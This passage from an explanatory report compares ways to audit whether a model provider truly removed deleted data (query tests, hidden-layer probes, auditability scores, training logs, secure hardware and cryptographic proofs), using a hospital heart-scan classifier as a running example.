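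For neural networks, the evidence is only experimental. Tang and colleagues trained 128 networks on a dataset of shopping records and 32 on CIFAR-10, then deleted 1,000 shopping records and 500 CIFAR-10 images. They imitated a dishonest provider by running only part of the unlearning. As the number of queries rose from 1 to 30, the auditor's errors fell and the advantage in the curiosity game grew. Ten random queries were enough to detect a provider that had done only a tenth of the unlearning. Deleting images from a single class exposed the remaining images of that class more than deleting images at random did.

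These results are consistent with the theorem, but more answers would help an auditor learn almost anything about a model. The results do not prove that the leak is unavoidable for neural networks, and the researchers leave that proof to future work.

Adding noise to the model's answers makes both games harder without removing the conflict, and the auditor can compensate with more queries. Training with differential privacy would limit what the auditor can learn about people whose data were retained, but it would also weaken the signal that reveals incomplete unlearning. An independent auditor who reports only the verdict would at least keep the model's answers from a hospital that might recognise another hospital's patients.

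### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With access to parameters, activations and gradients, an auditor can attack the model more effectively, study how it works and train it further. Access to code, data, documentation and internal test results lets the auditor examine how developers built the model and choose better tests. The paper also recommends that auditors state what access they had, because finding no problems through queries alone is weaker evidence than finding none in a full inspection.

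*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum an auditor should have, because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. A provider could hand over flawless records of a retrained model while still using the old one, so an auditor who examines documents should also query the deployed model. Access beyond black-box queries is worth having if it provides evidence about the removal process that outputs cannot.

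### Looking inside the model

Xue and colleagues divide verification methods into those that use a model's answers and those that use its parameters or values calculated from them. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained a probe on the hidden values at each layer of language models that had gone through unlearning, to tell whether a text belonged to the set the model was supposed to forget. The probes could still identify these texts after all the major unlearning methods they tested, even when the usual output scores suggested that unlearning had worked. The texts included material about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, BBC news articles and Harry Potter material.

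They then measured how much of this information the unlearning had removed. Let $Y$ record whether a text belongs to the forgotten set, $B$ be the original model's hidden values for that text, and $U$ the unlearned model's. The information each model holds about $Y$ splits into a shared part and a part found only in that model:

$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{only } B} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{only } U} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

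If half of the texts belong to the forgotten set, knowing whether a text belongs to it ($Y$) provides one bit of information. Suppose the original model contains 0.8 bits about $Y$, the unlearned model contains 0.5, and the two share 0.45. Unlearning then removed 0.35 bits and left 0.45. Goel and colleagues estimate the shared information by training one probe on each model and requiring the two probes to make the same predictions. They found that models with more shared information were more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct forgotten data.

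The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is a warning that information remains. Because the true amount could be higher than the estimate, a value near zero does not certify removal, although Goel and colleagues suggest that it could. A high value does not prove that the model trained on the texts either, because a probe may separate two groups of texts by subject, and it might do so even on a model that never trained on either group.

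Comparing the probe results with those from retrained networks, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did for the digit 3, helps resolve this. The auditor also has to check every layer. In one test, an edit reduced the share of variation a probe could explain to 1.4% at the edited layer, but a probe one layer later could explain 46%.

Both approaches need the provider's cooperation, because the first requires the original and unlearned models and the second requires several models retrained without the data. A provider that can train those models could deploy one of them instead. Even a perfect match would only mean that these probes found no difference, and the averaging example shows that it could not establish what the provider had done.

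### A score the provider computes

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that providers give users evidence of deletion in the form of an "auditability" score. The provider takes an answer and calculates how much less probable each token has become:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[\ln p_{\text{original}}(t) - \ln p_{\text{unlearned}}(t)\right].$$

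If unlearning lowers the probabilities of an answer's two tokens from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.05 and 0.2, the gaps are 2.30 and 1.39, and $G$ is 1.84. For an answer the model should retain, $G$ should be close to 0. The auditability score is the chance that a random forgotten answer has a higher $G$ than a random retained one.

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU. None did well on all four criteria: auditability, forgetting, keeping other knowledge and resisting membership attacks. As a remedy, if a method's auditability score is below 0.95, they first train the unlearned model further until $G$ on the forgotten answers reaches about 6, which makes each token roughly 400 times less probable on average. Then, when a user asks a question, the original model drafts an answer. The system calculates $G$ for the draft, rejects the draft if $G$ is too high, and has the original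 model try again without the rejected words.

A high score is possible even if the original model is still in use. The score compares the probabilities that two models assign to an answer, regardless of which model writes the answers users receive. In this design, the model trained on the deleted data drafts every answer, and the unlearned model only helps screen the drafts.

The system may still be useful as an output filter. Tiwary and colleagues report that it resisted membership attacks as well as a retrained model did and came close to that model on forgetting. But the user has to trust the provider's calculation, and, as with AFS, a score is not independent evidence if the provider trained the model to raise it.

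### Training records

A detailed training log contains saved versions of the model, the batch used at each step and the training settings. An auditor can start from one saved version, repeat the next step and check whether the result matches the following version. The auditor has to allow for small differences, because rounding varies between hardware.

Thudi and colleagues argue that a training log proves only that a training run was plausible. Researchers designed these logs to settle disputes over who trained a model, where a thief would have only the finished model. In a removal dispute, the provider has the complete record of the original training, so it could forge a convincing log much more easily. Rules against altering old logs would not prevent this, because the provider could write a new one.

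Logs are more useful alongside other evidence. An auditor who saved the old model's outputs can compare them with the new model's. If the provider says it retrained a neural network from new random starting values, but every output matches to the last decimal place, the log is not believable. Interviews and sworn statements, which the FTC used with Everalbum, add a legal penalty for lying.

Keeping logs can also conflict with removing the data. If the log contains the deleted scans, the provider still has them. The provider could replace each scan with a short digital fingerprint, but then the auditor could not repeat the steps that used those scans.

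### Secure hardware

Secure hardware lets an auditor verify the training without relying on the provider's account of it. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, runs a program without letting the computer's owner change it. The processor can then sign a statement of which program ran, what data it ran on, and which model it produced. Tang and colleagues cite a protocol by Weng and colleagues that verifies unlearning this way.

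The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's protection against tampering. The statement also covers only the data that entered the protected area, so someone still has to check that this data did not include copies of the deleted scans. The provider needs suitable hardware for the whole retraining run, which is much easier to arrange for a heart-scan classifier than for a large language model.

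### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, use a type of proof called a SNARK. It lets someone confirm that a long calculation was correct by checking a short piece of data, without repeating the calculation. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The provider gives every record a unique identifier.
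2. Whenever it adds data, it proves that it obtained the updated model by running an agreed training procedure on the updated dataset.
3. When a user asks for removal, it proves that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure.
4. It also gives the user a proof that the record is not in the new training set. This relies on a hash chain, a series of digital fingerprints in which each one depends on those before it.
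5. It repeats these proofs for later updates, so that it cannot quietly put the record back.

These proofs establish that the provider ran the agreed procedure, not that the procedure removes all traces of the data. Eisenhofer and colleagues allow both retraining and approximate methods, including backward training on the deleted record. Sarmasarkar and colleagues give evidence that backward training can leave strong traces, so a valid proof that the provider ran it would not show that the traces are gone. A hospital that wants complete removal should therefore insist on a proof of retraining.

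The protocol also does not stop a provider from adding the same scan again under a new identifier. A public log of all added records could in principle reveal the duplicate, but the match might instead come from an honest user with the same or a very similar record. In the consortium, this could happen when a patient visited two hospitals. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave the problem open. Thudi and colleagues saw this kind of proof as promising but thought it would need rules about where the data came from.

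The other obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks on small tasks with two possible answers. Proving the unlearning added little to the computation needed to prove the training, but *ZK-APEX* (2025) calls proofs of full retraining impractical and proposes proving approximate unlearning instead. *zkUnlearner* (2025) keeps full retraining and uses zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. It aims to make these proofs resistant to forgery.

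Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the privacy loss that Tang and colleagues found, because the hospital would not have to query the model about anyone's data. But Tang and colleagues warn that researchers have found ways to forge some proofs of unlearning. They think a sound audit will need to combine zero-knowledge proofs with differential privacy, and that no one has yet designed an audit that both protects the retained data and resists forgery.

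The table compares the options, assuming that the auditor can also confirm which model is in use.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Whom the auditor must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | That data probably remain, or that a test found no trace | The provider, to answer from the deployed model | Queries and comparison models |
| Hidden layers | That information remains inside the model | The provider, to supply the real models | Access to the original model or several retrained ones |
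| Training records | That a training run without the data is plausible | Whoever kept the records | Storage and staff time |
| Secure hardware | That a certain program ran on certain data | The chip maker and whoever checked the data | Special hardware for the whole run |
| Cryptographic proof | That the provider ran an agreed procedure without the listed record | Whoever checked the data for copies | Very heavy computation, so far only for small models |

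For the heart-scan classifier, retraining under supervision is probably the most practical choice. An inspector could check the list of scans, watch the training start and record a fingerprint of the finished model. The provider would then have to show that the deployed model has the same fingerprint. This requires trusting the inspector, but it avoids most of the statistical problems with output tests.

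### How often should a regulator inspect?

An auditor cannot supervise every removal, so it must decide how much to inspect. Lin and colleagues model this as a game. The provider chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, as measured by the $\varepsilon$ of certified unlearning, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run. Tests cost money, and a provider that fails one must pay a fine and correct the unlearning.

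Lin and colleagues find that the auditor's best response to more deletion requests can be to inspect less. In their model, the accuracy lost through unlearning is proportional to $s^2/\varepsilon$, where $s$ is the deleted share of the training data. If $s$ doubles, the loss at the same $\varepsilon$ quadruples, which gives the provider a strong reason to unlearn less thoroughly. Poor unlearning is easier to detect, so the auditor needs fewer tests. They note that China has recently reduced its audits while deletion requests have grown. This fits their result, but the regulator may have had other reasons.

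They also prove that an auditor gets a higher payoff by announcing the number of tests in advance than by keeping it secret, because the provider takes the announced number into account when deciding how thoroughly to unlearn. In simulations based on real data, announced inspections raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the provider's by up to 75% compared with an existing benchmark, though these percentages depend on the assumed fines and costs. The auditor should still keep secret which tests and records it will use, so that the provider cannot train the model to pass.

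The advice to inspect less rests on the assumption that weaker unlearning is easier to detect. This assumption follows from the theory of certified unlearning, but real tests may not be sensitive enough, as in Sarmasarkar and colleagues' six-batch audits of certified methods. The auditor's payoff also includes the cost of inspections, so the best policy for the regulator's budget may leave more of the patients' data in the model.
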